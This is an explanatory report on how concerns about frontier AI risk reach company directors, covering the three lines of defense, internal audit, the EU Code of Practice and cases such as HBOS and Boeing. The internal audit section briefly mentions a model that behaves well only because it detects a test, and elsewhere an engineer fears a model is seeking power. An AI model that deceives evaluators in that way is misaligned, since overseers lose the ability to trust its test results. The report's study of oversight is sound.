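# Corporate governance proposals for escalating AI risk concerns to company directors

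## How a safety concern reaches a company's directors

Corporate governance is the set of roles, rules and reporting lines through which a company's owners and directors oversee the people who run it. The board of directors appoints the chief executive and answers to the shareholders. Over the past few decades, banks and some other industries have added offices and committees to get bad news to the board early. Researchers have proposed that frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, do the same.

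Four arrangements come up most often. The three lines of defense model divides risk work among those who run the business, those who advise and challenge them, and those who independently check both. Internal audit is a permanent team that checks whether risk management works and reports to the board instead of to management. A board risk committee is a small group of directors who oversee risk for the whole board. An independent officer oversees the company's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argues for the first in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) and for the second in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023).

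*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in November 2026, cites more than two dozen sources who think the gap between what AI can do and what people can control is widening dangerously fast. *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026), a summary of the same reporting, says staff also accuse management of putting the race ahead of safety. If one of these employees is right about a particular model and management is wrong, would the concern reach the directors, and would anyone protect the employee who raised it?

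### What directors do and what they know

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes principles of corporate governance that many regulators use as a reference. Under the 2023 version, a board reviews strategy and risk policy, sets the pay of top managers, and monitors the chief executive, replacing them when necessary. Schuett gives examples closer to AI, in which directors could remove a chief executive who repeatedly put profit before safety, or block a partnership with the military. It matters whether a concern reaches the board mainly because nobody else inside the company can overrule the chief executive.

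An executive director also has a management job at the company, such as chief executive. An outside, or non-executive, director has no such job and usually has another career. Some countries put both kinds on a single board, while others keep executives off the supervisory board. An independent director is an outside director who also has no significant financial or family ties to the company or its managers.

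Outside directors can judge management because they are separate from it, but this also means they know much less than management does. They work part-time and depend on what executives choose to tell them, which may be what the directors would like to hear. Schuett describes this as an information asymmetry, in which the board is legally responsible for overseeing risk but executives hold the information. Concerns can be lost even if nobody lies. A research team summarises its results for a manager, who summarises them for an executive, who gives the board one slide, and doubts are often cut first.

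The OECD recommends that outside directors have access to people such as the internal auditor and the head of risk, and that they can hire independent advisers at the company's expense. It also recommends that companies that rely on complex risk models tell directors about the shortcomings of those models. The drafters presumably had financial models in mind, but tests for dangerous AI capabilities are also imperfect tools that produce reassuring or alarming numbers.

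*Marchand v. Barnhill* was a 2019 Delaware case that followed a foodborne illness outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell. According to the law firm Troutman's summary, shareholders alleged that management gave the board only favorable information about food safety while problems mounted, and that the board had no process requiring anything more. The Delaware Supreme Court decided only that the allegations were strong enough to support an inference that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Two years later, a lower Delaware court let a similar suit proceed against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes. In *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), lawyers at the firm concluded that boards need to monitor "mission critical" safety risks and document that they do.

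Boeing settled and rebuilt its reporting, but its experience shows that directors can receive many reports and still not learn the fact that matters. In a second suit, *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, the judge, Zurn (2026), describes a board that discussed airplane safety at every meeting and got regular updates on defects, repairs and a confidential program for employees' concerns. Even so, a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet in January 2024. Workers had removed four bolts to make a repair, had not put them back, and had kept no record of removing them. Zurn dismissed the suit in August 2026. None of the reporting had put the directors on notice of continuing violations of law or of a risk of serious harm to the company, and much of it had nothing to do with the causes of the blowout.

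Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, testified in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed", Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported for The Verge. Other former directors criticised the honesty of the chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). These accounts come from one side of the dispute. The jury sided with Altman, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) records, but Musk's complaint was that the company had betrayed its nonprofit mission, so the verdict is little evidence of how well informed the board was. Some of the directors who fired Altman in November 2023 then had to resign themselves, so a board's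 formal power over a chief executive can also be weaker than it looks.

### Dissent, noncompliance and disclosure outside the company

Employees who worry about a model may raise different kinds of concern. Dissent is disagreement with a safety judgment, whether or not anyone broke a rule, such as "I think this test missed something." Reporting noncompliance means telling someone that the company has broken the law or its own safety framework, such as "We promised to run this test and we didn't." Disclosure outside the company means taking either kind of concern to a regulator, a court, a journalist or the public. The people who spoke to Mills were mostly expressing a judgment about danger, so they were taking dissent to the press.

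Companies and courts treat dissent and noncompliance very differently. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, shareholders can sue directors for failing to oversee the company, but they must show that the directors acted in bad faith, for example by setting up no reporting system or by knowingly ignoring one. Zurn separates the risks inherent in a business from the risk of breaking the law, and quotes the maxim that business risks "are shades of gray" while legal compliance is "black and white". Zurn's opinion cites an earlier ruling that no Delaware case had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk.

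Directors of an AI company therefore face some legal risk if they ignore a credible report of lawbreaking, but very little if they never hear about a disagreement over a test. The risk from a breach of the company's own safety framework falls somewhere in between, because the company has broken a promise but has acted illegally only if a statute requires it to follow the framework.

Reporting channels tend to be designed for reports of misconduct. The OECD recommends a confidential contact point for employees, run by the audit committee or an ethics committee, for concerns about unethical or illegal behaviour that might also compromise the financial statements. An engineer's concern that a safety test was too easy does not fall into that category.

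The line between dissent and noncompliance is also blurrier than the definitions suggest. Safety frameworks can commit a company to pause when its safeguards are inadequate, and because a pause is extremely expensive, Schuett expects the people involved to feel strong pressure to find the safeguards adequate. They might comply only superficially. An employee who sees a test that meets the framework's wording but defeats its purpose could reasonably raise it as either dissent or noncompliance. If the company's channel accepts only reports of rule-breaking, whoever sorts the reports decides whether the concern qualifies.

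Reporting a concern outside the company can also expose details of what a dangerous model can do, which may be harmful to publish. This is one of Schuett's reasons for wanting a trusted contact inside the company. Many people never report concerns to anyone because they feel loyal to their colleagues or fear punishment.

### A disputed test, nine days before release

In a hypothetical case, a frontier AI developer is nine days from releasing a new model. Its safety framework requires it to test whether the model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, and to add safeguards if the score crosses a threshold. The model scored below the threshold. An evaluator on the research team believes the test understated the model's abilities because it allowed few attempts at each task and gave the model poor software tools, while a determined attacker would make more attempts with better tools.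 The research lead has looked at the same results and disagrees.

No one has broken a rule. The company ran the test it had promised and recorded the score honestly, so the evaluator's message is dissent rather than a report of misconduct. No one has made threats, although the research lead writes the evaluator's performance review.

There are decent reasons to take the evaluator seriously. Schuett points out that the people who develop a model often test it too, and that their strong incentives to ship may lead them to play down a worrying result without noticing. It is also unclear how well laboratory tests predict behaviour in the real world. Schuett sketches a harsher version of this dispute, in which a research lead threatens to fire an engineer for speaking up about signs of power-seeking in a model.

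The research lead has a case as well. An evaluator can call any test too weak, because one can always imagine a better-equipped attacker. Probably every major release has a few people on staff who think it is a mistake, and a board that stopped for each of them would never release anything. A reporting route works if the directors learn of the disagreement, in a form they can understand, while they can still act on it, even if they then decide against the evaluator.

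At a research company, a concern ordinarily passes through several levels of management before it reaches the board. Schuett assigns the lowest level of responsibility for risk to research leads, the next to managers of broader research areas, and the next to an executive such as the chief scientific officer. Including the chief executive, there are four people between the evaluator and the board, and the first is the research lead the evaluator disagrees with.

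### Six questions for any reporting route

The evaluator needs a protected route to the directors, one that the managers concerned cannot block or punish the evaluator for using. Six questions help determine whether an arrangement provides such a route.

1. **Who receives the concern?** It matters whether this person understands capability tests. A lawyer on a hotline may not see why the number of attempts per task is important.
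2. **Who can stop it on the way?** This includes anyone who can delay it past the release date, or rewrite it until it sounds harmless.
3. **Does the route keep the employee's identity confidential?** Leaving off the name may not be enough. If only three people worked on the test, the research lead will guess.
4. **What prevents retaliation?** Retaliation covers dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or equity, and other punishment for raising a concern. It is a live issue in the industry: according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a former engineer at Musk's AI company xAI has sued, claiming that it fired him for that reason. A court would have to decide whether it did.
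5. **Must anyone answer?** A duty to reply, with a deadline, is what separates a reporting route from a suggestion box. With nine days left, a promise to respond within a month is worthless.
6. **Does dissent count, as well as rule-breaking?** If it doesn't, the evaluator has no standing to use the route at all, however good the answers to the other five.

The ordinary chain of managers does badly on most of these questions. The research lead receives the concern, can stop it from going further, and knows who raised it. Nothing in the chain prevents retaliation or obliges anyone to reply. The chain does well only on the last question, because employees disagree with their managers about technical judgments all the time and don't need a special category of concern to do so.

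### The arithmetic of passing a concern upward

An example with invented numbers helps show why the second question matters so much. Suppose each of the four managers independently has an 80% chance of passing the concern on, which seems fairly generous. Then suppose the company adds a separate route to the board that works 60% of the time. Finally, suppose one of the four managers is hostile and passes the concern on only 20% of the time.

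| How the concern travels | Working | Chance it reaches the directors |
|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary managers | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 41% |
| Four ordinary managers, plus a separate route | 1 − (0.59 × 0.40) | 76% |
| Three ordinary managers and a hostile one | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 | 10% |
| The same, plus a separate route that avoids the hostile manager | 1 − (0.90 × 0.40) | 64% |
| The same, plus a separate route that also runs through the hostile manager | 0.2 × [1 − (0.488 × 0.25)] | 18% |

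If there are two routes, the concern fails to reach the directors only if both fail, so its chance of arriving is calculated as one minus the product of the two chances of failure.

In the last row, the hostile manager makes a single decision that governs both routes, and lets the concern through 20% of the time. When that happens, the other three managers all pass it on in 51.2% of cases, so the chain fails in 48.8%. The remaining steps of the separate route fail 25% of the time. Both routes therefore fail in about 12% of these cases, and at least one delivers the concern in the other 88%. Since the hostile manager lets the concern through only 20% of the time, it reaches the directors about 18% of the time overall.

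The separate route in that row is no worse designed than the one above it. With an ordinary manager in the hostile manager's place, it would work 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of the time, as before. The drop from 64% to 18% comes entirely from one person's position on the route. Improving the other steps hardly helps, because even if they all worked perfectly, the concern would arrive only 20% of the time. Such a route might look respectable on an organisation chart. It could be a hotline whose reports go first to an executive who wants the release, or a risk team whose head needs that executive's approval before writing to the board.

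The gain from 41% to 76% assumes that the two routes fail independently. If the whole company is under pressure to release, the people who run the separate route feel that pressure too, so the two routes will tend to fail on the same occasions and the gain will be smaller. The calculation also leaves out that a determined evaluator can try more than once, or find a colleague who shares the worry, which would make the estimates too low.

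The model also assumes that a concern either arrives or doesn't, but managers mostly soften concerns. "The evaluator thinks this model could help with a serious attack" may reach the chief executive as "the team had a good discussion about test settings". How long a concern takes to arrive matters as much as the probability that it arrives. If each of the four managers took two days before passing the concern on, it would reach the board on the eighth day, and the directors would have one day to read it, ask questions and decide.

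## The three lines of defense model

The three lines of defense model lets the evaluator raise a concern with people outside the chain of four managers. A risk team and an internal audit team each have their own connection to the directors, so the research lead can no longer stop a concern by not passing it on. The concern may still not reach the directors, because the risk team might not understand it or might be too dependent on the chief executive to press it.

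The model's origins are unclear. Schuett mentions theories that trace it to the military, sport and quality control. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank regulators, suggested something similar in 1999, and the first explicit mentions probably date from 2003. Regulators began recommending the model after the financial crisis of 2007–08, and it spread quickly. The Institute of Internal Auditors published the best-known version in 2013 and revised it in 2020. Schuett mainly uses the revised version.

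### Who would fill each line

The first line is the people who build and sell the product. They are closest to its risks, so they are responsible for managing them. At an AI company, they work out what could go wrong with a model, estimate how likely and how severe each problem would be, and add safeguards. At a research lab, the managers between the evaluator and the chief executive share this responsibility.

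At a large technology company, the first line runs from the manager of each AI product up to an executive such as the chief technology officer. If AI is only one component of a product, Schuett would start with that component's lead, such as the research lead for WaveNet, a speech model that became part of Google Assistant. Schuett advises against splitting the executive role between two people, because that can dilute responsibility.

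The second line helps and challenges the first. Its staff draft policies, train people and supply expertise that researchers lack, such as knowledge of the law. They also monitor whether the first line's risk work is effective, typically by tracking indicators such as the number of risks identified, the number of incidents and the share of staff with the right training. A risk management team led by a senior executive, the chief risk officer, does most of this work. Lawyers and compliance staff belong to the second line if they only advise, but Schuett counts them in the first if they have the power to make decisions.

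In 2023, large technology companies already had risk teams, but these mostly dealt with threats to the business, such as lawsuits and bad publicity. Schuett proposes expanding their role rather than setting up a separate AI risk team, because a separate team could make it unclear who is responsible. Research labs usually had no risk team. Schuett names one exception, OpenAI's Preparedness team, which was new at the time.

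Schuett thinks AI labs should arguably not assign the second line to their safety, ethics and policy teams, noting that these teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. That may be sensible in principle, but it would leave some of the people best able to judge a capability test outside the group responsible for challenging it.

The third line is internal audit, led by a chief audit executive, which checks the work of the other two. Most large technology companies already have an internal audit team and would need to assign part of it to AI. Most research labs would have to create a team or give the job to at least one person.

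Two reporting lines would run to the board alongside the ordinary chain of managers. The chief risk officer reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The chief audit executive bypasses the chief executive and reports to the board's audit committee, which consists mainly of outside directors. First-line managers also report to the board on risk. The chief risk officer's dual reporting is a weak point, because an officer who wants to warn the risk committee about a release also answers to the chief executive who wants the release to go ahead.

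### The disputed test, line by line

The evaluator who thinks the cyberattack test was too easy works in the first line, as does the research lead, who has the authority to decide that the test was good enough and has already done so. This is consistent with the model, in which the person closest to a risk is responsible for it. Here that person is the research lead, with whom the evaluator disagrees.

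The risk team would probably receive the score and a short description of the method. Its indicators would look healthy, since the research team ran the test on time and nobody has reported an incident. The compliance staff would confirm that the company did what its safety framework promised. Neither group would know that anyone disagreed unless somebody told them. Schuett draws on a 2015 study of the model by Zhivitskaya, who warned that people in the second line may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

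The evaluator can take the concern to the risk team. A good risk officer would ask whether the research team could rerun the test with more attempts and better tools before the release, which might settle much of the argument in a few days. If the research lead refused and the chief executive agreed with the refusal, the chief risk officer could go to the risk committee. On this route, the concern would pass through only two people before reaching the directors, a member of the risk team and the chief risk officer. If each passed it on 80% of the time, as in the earlier invented example, it would reach the directors 64% of the time, compared with 41% through the four managers.

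Internal auditors are unlikely to help within nine days because they work mostly from a yearly plan. They are better placed to notice that a company's tests have been too easy for two years than that one test was too easy last week.

Either of the two people on the risk team's route is free to drop the concern, because the model only sets duties between parts of the company, or from those parts to the board. The risk team must monitor the research team but has no duty to the evaluator, who cannot insist that the chief risk officer read the message, give a reason for rejecting it or pass it on. The model also has no rule that keeps the evaluator's name confidential or protects them from a bad performance review.

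The model gives individual employees no right of appeal. This is hardly a mistake, since Schuett wrote about how companies should assign and coordinate roles, and a company could add such a right. But a company that adopts just the three lines improves the evaluator's chances of reaching the directors only if the risk team happens to be curious and brave.

### The EU's version

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as carrying "systemic risk". The European Commission describes the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a voluntary tool, written by independent experts, that companies can use to show compliance. The Commission released it in July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the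 duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and enforcement was set to begin on August 2, 2026. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its obligations.

Commitment 8 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. The division clearly resembles the three lines of defense model, though the commitment never uses that phrase.

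| Responsibility in the Code | Who holds it | Closest match in Schuett's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body | The board and its committees |
| Ownership | Executives who run core activities such as research or product development, with operational managers below them | First line |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run those activities | Second line |
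| Assurance | A chief audit executive, a head of internal audit or a relevant sub-committee, with support from internal audit or an equivalent and from outside checkers as appropriate | Third line |

Both Schuett and the Code use the phrase "cascading responsibility structure" for the way executives delegate parts of the job to managers. Schuett had earlier suggested that technical standards under the AI Act should include the three lines model.

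Under the Code, a company that makes all four assignments in the table, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have met the measure, but companies can also divide the work in other ways that suit their structure. Small and mid-sized companies face lighter requirements. For example, they can give oversight to a single director, and they need only one executive to support and monitor risk work.

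Two provisions of the Code strengthen the second line. The executive who monitors risk must not also be responsible for research or product development, which would rule out appointing the evaluator's chief scientific officer. Signatories also promise that their top management bodies will oversee the allocation of suitable staff, money, information and computing power to the people with risk responsibilities. Computing power matters a great deal in the evaluator's case, because a risk team that can't rerun a test has to take the research lead's word for the result.

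The Code requires the person in charge of assurance to report to the board or another independent body, but its measure on responsibilities does not require the same of the chief risk officer. A company could apparently satisfy that measure with a chief risk officer who reports only to the chief executive, which is less than Schuett proposed.

Commitment 8 doesn't give the evaluator an appeal either, although it lists open challenge and the absence of retaliation among the signs of a healthy risk culture. The Code might help the evaluator indirectly. Its glossary sets a quality standard for tests, and a company can show that it has met the standard by, for example, using large enough samples. The glossary also describes the technical work of drawing out everything a model can do. An evaluator at a company that had signed the Code could argue that a test with few attempts and poor tools fell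 short of the standard, and so report noncompliance instead of only dissenting.

### Widely used, hardly tested

Most organisations that know the model say they use it. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of whom said their organisation followed the Institute of Internal Auditors' version. In a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said they had implemented the model, including 96% of those at financial institutions.

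The surveys asked internal auditors, who have a professional interest in the model because it gives internal audit its own line. The 2015 figure also leaves out respondents who weren't familiar with the model, so the share of all organisations using it was probably lower. Neither figure shows whether the second line in these companies ever challenged anyone. Schuett found no mention of the model in large technology companies' filings to the US securities regulator, and no public sign that AI research labs had adopted it by 2023. The large technology companies all seemed to have internal audit, however.

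Schuett also looked for good studies of whether the model reduces risk to an acceptable level, keeps directors aware of the main risks or helps companies follow the rules, but there did not seem to be any. The nearest was a study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark, which linked closer adherence to first- and second-line practices with better financial performance. There is some evidence for internal audit on its own, much of it from surveys. In a 2018 article that Schuett quotes, Davies and Zhivitskaya called the model's effectiveness "untested".

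This is understandable. No one can randomly assign banks to have a risk department, and companies set up the three lines so differently that they are hard to compare. Schuett also suspects that academics prefer to study profits because practitioners care about them. Even a good study of banks might not apply to AI companies, which do far more research and make products that create a wider range of risks.

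People in the financial industry give mixed accounts. *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), by the financial markets standards body FMSB, describes firms that kept working on their risk systems but continued to have problems large and small, so people periodically concluded that the model was badly designed, badly implemented or both. According to *The three lines of defence*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, banks including HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander have revised their versions of the model. A senior risk manager at a large American bank said "we're about 80% of the way there", up from 30% three or four years earlier. This is somewhat encouraging, but supervisors have been pushing large banks for years, and an AI company starting now should probably expect to spend a few years at 30%.

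### What went wrong in banks

*The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) identifies weaknesses in the three lines model from bank failures and scandals. One weakness was that banks told traders to control risk but rewarded them mainly for profit. Before the 2007–08 crisis, UBS's investment bank built up large positions in American mortgage securities, and general reports watered the information down so much that top managers did not see the true exposure. An evaluator's warning about an AI model could similarly be watered down before it reached directors if a research lead's bonus depended on the release date.

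Another weakness is a lack of expertise in the second line. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at Société Générale in France, held unauthorised positions for more than a year. Back-office and risk staff noticed irregularities and opened several inquiries, but Kerviel gave them false answers and nobody pressed him hard enough. Arndorfer and Minto point out that first-line staff tend to be more senior and better paid than the people checking them. An AI company's risk team would have the same problem, since the people who know how to get the best performance out of a model mostly work in research. If a research lead wrongly said that a test had allowed enough attempts, whether by mistake or on purpose, a risk officer might have no way to tell.

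Risk departments can also lose their independence gradually, a process called capture. They formally report to the board but deal with senior managers from day to day, and over time they may come to depend on the managers they are meant to check or adopt their views. Auditors can be slow to report problems. Those at UBS found weaknesses in the controls of the critical mortgage trading desk but took months to finish their report.

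Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth line of external auditors and government supervisors who would work closely with the internal auditors. Schuett is sceptical, citing arguments that extra lines would overcomplicate the model and that neither firms nor regulators want structural changes. Schuett also notes that the alternatives are far less popular, but this seems a weak argument because so little is known about whether the three lines model works.

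A harsher criticism is that the three lines can make a company less careful. *Changing banking for good* (2013), the final report of the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, concluded that the system had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that banks had blurred responsibilities, that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the front line, and that much of the work had become box-ticking. Davies and Zhivitskaya raise a similar worry: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". In the evaluator's company, the research lead might feel comfortable releasing the model because the risk team hasn't objected, even though the risk team is simply deferring to the research lead's judgment.

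Schuett agrees that companies should take such criticisms seriously but does not think they undermine the model as a whole. Practitioners have improved it over the years, and Schuett believes that how a company implements it matters most.

This reasonably answers some of the criticisms, since a company can raise the pay and status of its risk staff. It is less convincing as a defense of the model in general, because if every failure counts as poor implementation, no failure could count against the model. Schuett accepts that past scandals are weak evidence against it. The failures also happened at banks with large budgets and a regulator watching, and it isn't clear why an AI company acting voluntarily would do better.

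### Paul Moore and HBOS

In 2002, Paul Moore, a barrister and former partner at the accounting firm KPMG, became head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, the British bank formed from the Halifax and the Bank of Scotland. His job was to check that executives followed the rules of the Financial Services Authority, the regulator at the time, and his plan for the department called for "a truly effective second line of defence". He described what happened in a memorandum to a parliamentary committee in February 2009, reprinted in full in *A Case Study in Risk Management Failure* (van Deventer, 2009). His former bosses disputed his account.

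Moore's department reviewed whether the bank's sales culture was out of control and concluded that it was. He told the board to think very carefully about how much sales growth the bank could manage without putting customers and staff at risk. The minutes left this out. Moore complained to his boss, the chief financial officer Mike Ellis, who replied that the minutes were fine and suggested he take any concerns to the company secretary.

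On another occasion, the papers for the board's audit committee did not include the full version of a critical report on the Halifax's controls, although Moore had submitted it. He circulated it himself. Ellis replied, "This really looks bad and just look at the circulation list!" The committee's chairman thanked Moore and said he now understood how serious the issues were.

Moore's warnings therefore reached at least some of the directors, even though his boss could interfere with them. James Crosby, the chief executive, still dismissed him soon afterwards, writing that the decision was "mine and mine alone". Moore says he took the matter to the chairman of the audit committee and to the regulator, where Crosby was a non-executive director, and that neither protected him. He couldn't use the bank's internal whistleblowing arrangements because he managed them. His replacement was a former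 sales manager who had never worked in risk. Moore sued under whistleblowing law, and in 2005 HBOS paid him substantial damages in a settlement that barred him from speaking about it.

HBOS presented the dismissal as a redundancy. Moore replied that his post could not have been redundant because the regulator required the bank to fill it, The Herald reported. Andy Hornby, who later became chief executive, and Lord Stevenson, the former chairman, denied Moore's claims to MPs, according to Property Week. The bank's auditors also sided with HBOS in a report, though Moore says they never interviewed key witnesses. Crosby resigned as the regulator's deputy chairman once the memorandum became public, according to the Risk.net article *Crosby resigns from FSA following HBOS allegations*.

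HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008. The government put in billions of pounds and Lloyds took the bank over. In 2013 the parliamentary commission on banking standards blamed a "colossal failure of senior management and the Board" (UK Parliament, *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management”*, 2013). The commission described the board as "a model of self-delusion, of the triumph of process over purpose" (quoted on the law blog Corporate Law and Governance, 2013).

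Hobby (2013), in *An Accident Waiting to Happen*, takes the commission's report as confirmation of Moore's allegations. The report does seem to support him on the bank's culture and controls. But the commission estimated that losses in the corporate, international and treasury divisions would have been enough to make the bank insolvent, and the warnings Moore documents in most detail were about retail sales. The bank might therefore have failed even if its directors had done everything Moore asked at the Halifax. The regulators' review, quoted in Littleton Chambers (2020), found that the board knew too little about banking to challenge the corporate and international divisions effectively.

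He also told them more generally that HBOS was growing too fast. The regulator reportedly told the board in 2004 that its growth strategy was "an accident waiting to happen", according to *Strategic risk management*, a study of the bank's failure. Better reporting lines would not have fixed the problem, because the directors had already heard a version of the warning from both him and the regulator.

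Moore was in a much stronger position than the evaluator. He had a formal duty to challenge executives, the regulator's approval for his role and regular access to a board committee. Schuett proposes a reporting line from the chief risk officer to the risk committee. Moore requested a similar direct line to the non-executive directors, and Ellis reprimanded him for it. That reporting line would not have stopped Crosby from dismissing him.

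In the memorandum, Moore proposed that risk and compliance staff report to a non-executive director at least as much as to an executive. He also proposed barring companies from dismissing the head of a control function without a full, minuted meeting of the non-executives, a right of reply and the regulator's approval. City A.M.'s *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned* reports that he later told the parliamentary commission that the usual reporting lines create a conflict of interest, because the executives who receive risk concerns are also responsible for growth.

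The rule on dismissal would protect the head of a department, but a junior employee at HBOS would still have depended on Moore, and then on the former sales manager who replaced him, to pass on a concern.

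## Internal audit that reports to the board

At HBOS, Paul Moore asked for direct access to the non-executive directors and was reprimanded. The head of internal audit, the chief audit executive, is supposed to have that access from the start. Executives who want to release an AI model therefore have less formal power over internal audit than over the risk team, whose head also answers to the chief executive.

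Schuett uses "internal audit" to mean only the team that reports to the board, though people outside corporate governance often use the term for any check a company runs on itself. The evaluator's team tests models and reports to the research lead, so it isn't internal audit in Schuett's sense, however carefully it works. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team comes closer. Its explicit mandate is to show how the company's own methods for making its models behave as intended could fail, and Schuett thinks internal auditors with enough technical skill could do similar work. But a team like that can tell the board how far to trust management only if it reports to the board.

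The auditors don't have to be employees. A company can hire an outside firm to do all of its internal audit work, and it still counts as internal audit if the firm reports to the board.

### Who appoints, pays and removes the head

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) divide power over internal audit between the board and senior management.

| Matter | The board | Senior management |
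|---|---|---|
| Hiring and dismissing the chief audit executive | Authorises both | Gives its views |
| The chief audit executive's pay and performance review | Gives its views | Decides |
| Charter, audit plan and budget | Approves them | Gives its views on the charter |
| Reporting | Hears results directly from the chief audit executive | Supervises day to day, ideally through the chief executive |
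| Access to records, staff and property | Works with management to make it unrestricted | Works with the board and other managers to the same end |

The board should also meet the chief audit executive without managers present at least once a year, and the Institute considers quarterly meetings better practice. A chief audit executive who disagrees with senior management about the scope or findings of an audit must give the directors the facts so that they can decide whether to step in. Under the three lines model, the risk team has no such duty.

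These rules would have helped Moore in one respect. James Crosby could dismiss him on his own authority, whereas under the standards a chief executive needs the board's authority to remove the head of internal audit. The rules are weaker on pay, which management decides after hearing the board's views. An executive who controls someone's bonus may be able to put pressure on them without threatening their job.

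The Institute also lists signs that an internal audit function has lost its independence. Managers might hold back records, press auditors to change a finding, or cut the budget until the team can't do its work. Another sign is a chief audit executive who reports to the chief financial officer while auditing departments that officer runs.

The Institute is a professional body and can't oblige any board to follow its standards. Even at a company that adopts them, the chief audit executive can agree with the board and management that one of the conditions in the table is unnecessary, as long as he or she documents the reasons and whatever compensates for its absence. So employees can't learn much from an AI company's statement that it follows the standards. They would need to read the charter, which has to state whom the chief audit executive reports to.

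### What auditors could find, and what they could tell the board

Schuett argues that internal audit at frontier AI developers could find weak risk practices, give the board a more accurate picture and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

Much of the discussion of weak practices concerns tests of dangerous capabilities. A company may not test for a particular capability, so auditors could examine how it chooses its tests and ask industry bodies which tests other developers run. Auditors could also judge how informative early results are by using them to predict later ones. A model might behave well only because it detects a test, and auditors with the right skills could look for that kind of deception.

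When researchers test their own models, Schuett suggests that auditors oversee discussions of the results and challenge interpretations that look biased. This is the remedy closest to the evaluator's problem. If an auditor had been present when the evaluator and the research lead discussed the cyberattack score, someone outside the team would already have known that they disagreed, and the evaluator would not have needed to find someone to tell.

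Auditors could also attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether a company follows its safety framework in substance or only in form. They could hire outside specialists to try to breach the company's security and report whatever they obtained.

The argument for having internal audit report to the board is that the chief risk officer tells directors how large the risks are, while the chief audit executive tells them how far to trust that assessment. In the disputed release, the chief risk officer would probably report that the model scored below the threshold, and the chief audit executive might add that the test allowed few attempts and that nobody outside the research team had checked it. A director with no technical background can act on the audit report, if only by asking why the testing was limited in these ways.

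Schuett cites the OpenAI board that fired Sam Altman as an example of a badly informed board, but admits that it is hard to tell what internal audit would have changed. It probably would have changed little if the problem was the chief executive's candour in general, since auditors mostly examine processes.

### From the evaluator to the audit committee

Suppose the evaluator writes to the internal audit team nine days before the release. The auditor may be an accountant by training who doesn't understand what the number of attempts per task means. But the auditor should be able to see records and question staff without the research lead's permission, which the evaluator and the risk team probably can't do. By the second or third day, the auditor could have the test logs, the research lead's reasons and the opinions of the other people who worked on the test.

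A proper audit would take too long. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample plan that allots 100 days to auditing a company's cyberattack tests. The quickest formal review it describes takes six to eight weeks.

The auditor doesn't have to settle who is right, though. The auditor could write a one-page note recording that two qualified people disagree about whether the test was hard enough, that the one responsible for the model decided the matter, and the release date. Someone who knows nothing about AI could check each of these facts in a couple of days. The chief audit executive could then telephone the chair of the audit committee. If the committee took an interest, it could ask the chief executive to have the test rerun with more attempts and better tools before the release.

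The board's audit committee might not take an interest in concerns about AI risk. Audit committees mostly oversee the accounts, and the complaints that American law requires them to receive are about accounting and auditing. A chair who has spent a career in finance could reasonably think that an argument over a model's test settings should be handled elsewhere.

Two people on this route, the auditor and the chief audit executive, could drop the concern, so with the earlier invented numbers it has a 64% chance of reaching the board, the same as through the risk team. An evaluator who tried the four managers, the risk team and internal audit would get through about 92% of the time if the three routes failed independently. People on all three routes would feel some pressure to release, but those in internal audit would probably feel it least.

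Concerns raised with internal audit may not stay confidential. Internal auditors have a professional duty to protect what they learn, but the Institute says the chief audit executive should tell senior management about private talks with the board unless that would be inappropriate, for example because the talk concerned impropriety by a senior manager. The research lead has done nothing improper, so by default senior managers might hear that the conversation took place. With only three people on the test, they could guess the rest.

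The standards don't protect the evaluator from a bad performance review or entitle them to a reply. Schuett suggests that auditors could advise whistleblowers on how to protect themselves, which would be useful but wouldn't itself protect them.

Schuett concedes that acting as a contact for whistleblowers "is not a typical role of internal audit" and notes only that the literature has discussed it, citing a 1999 article. The argument is about misconduct, but Schuett's example, an engineer who thinks a model is starting to seek power, involves a technical judgment. An auditor who follows that argument might turn the evaluator away for the same reason a hotline would, because nobody has broken a rule. A board could fix this by stating in the charter that internal audit accepts reports of disagreements about safety judgments.

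### Design choices that affect staff concerns

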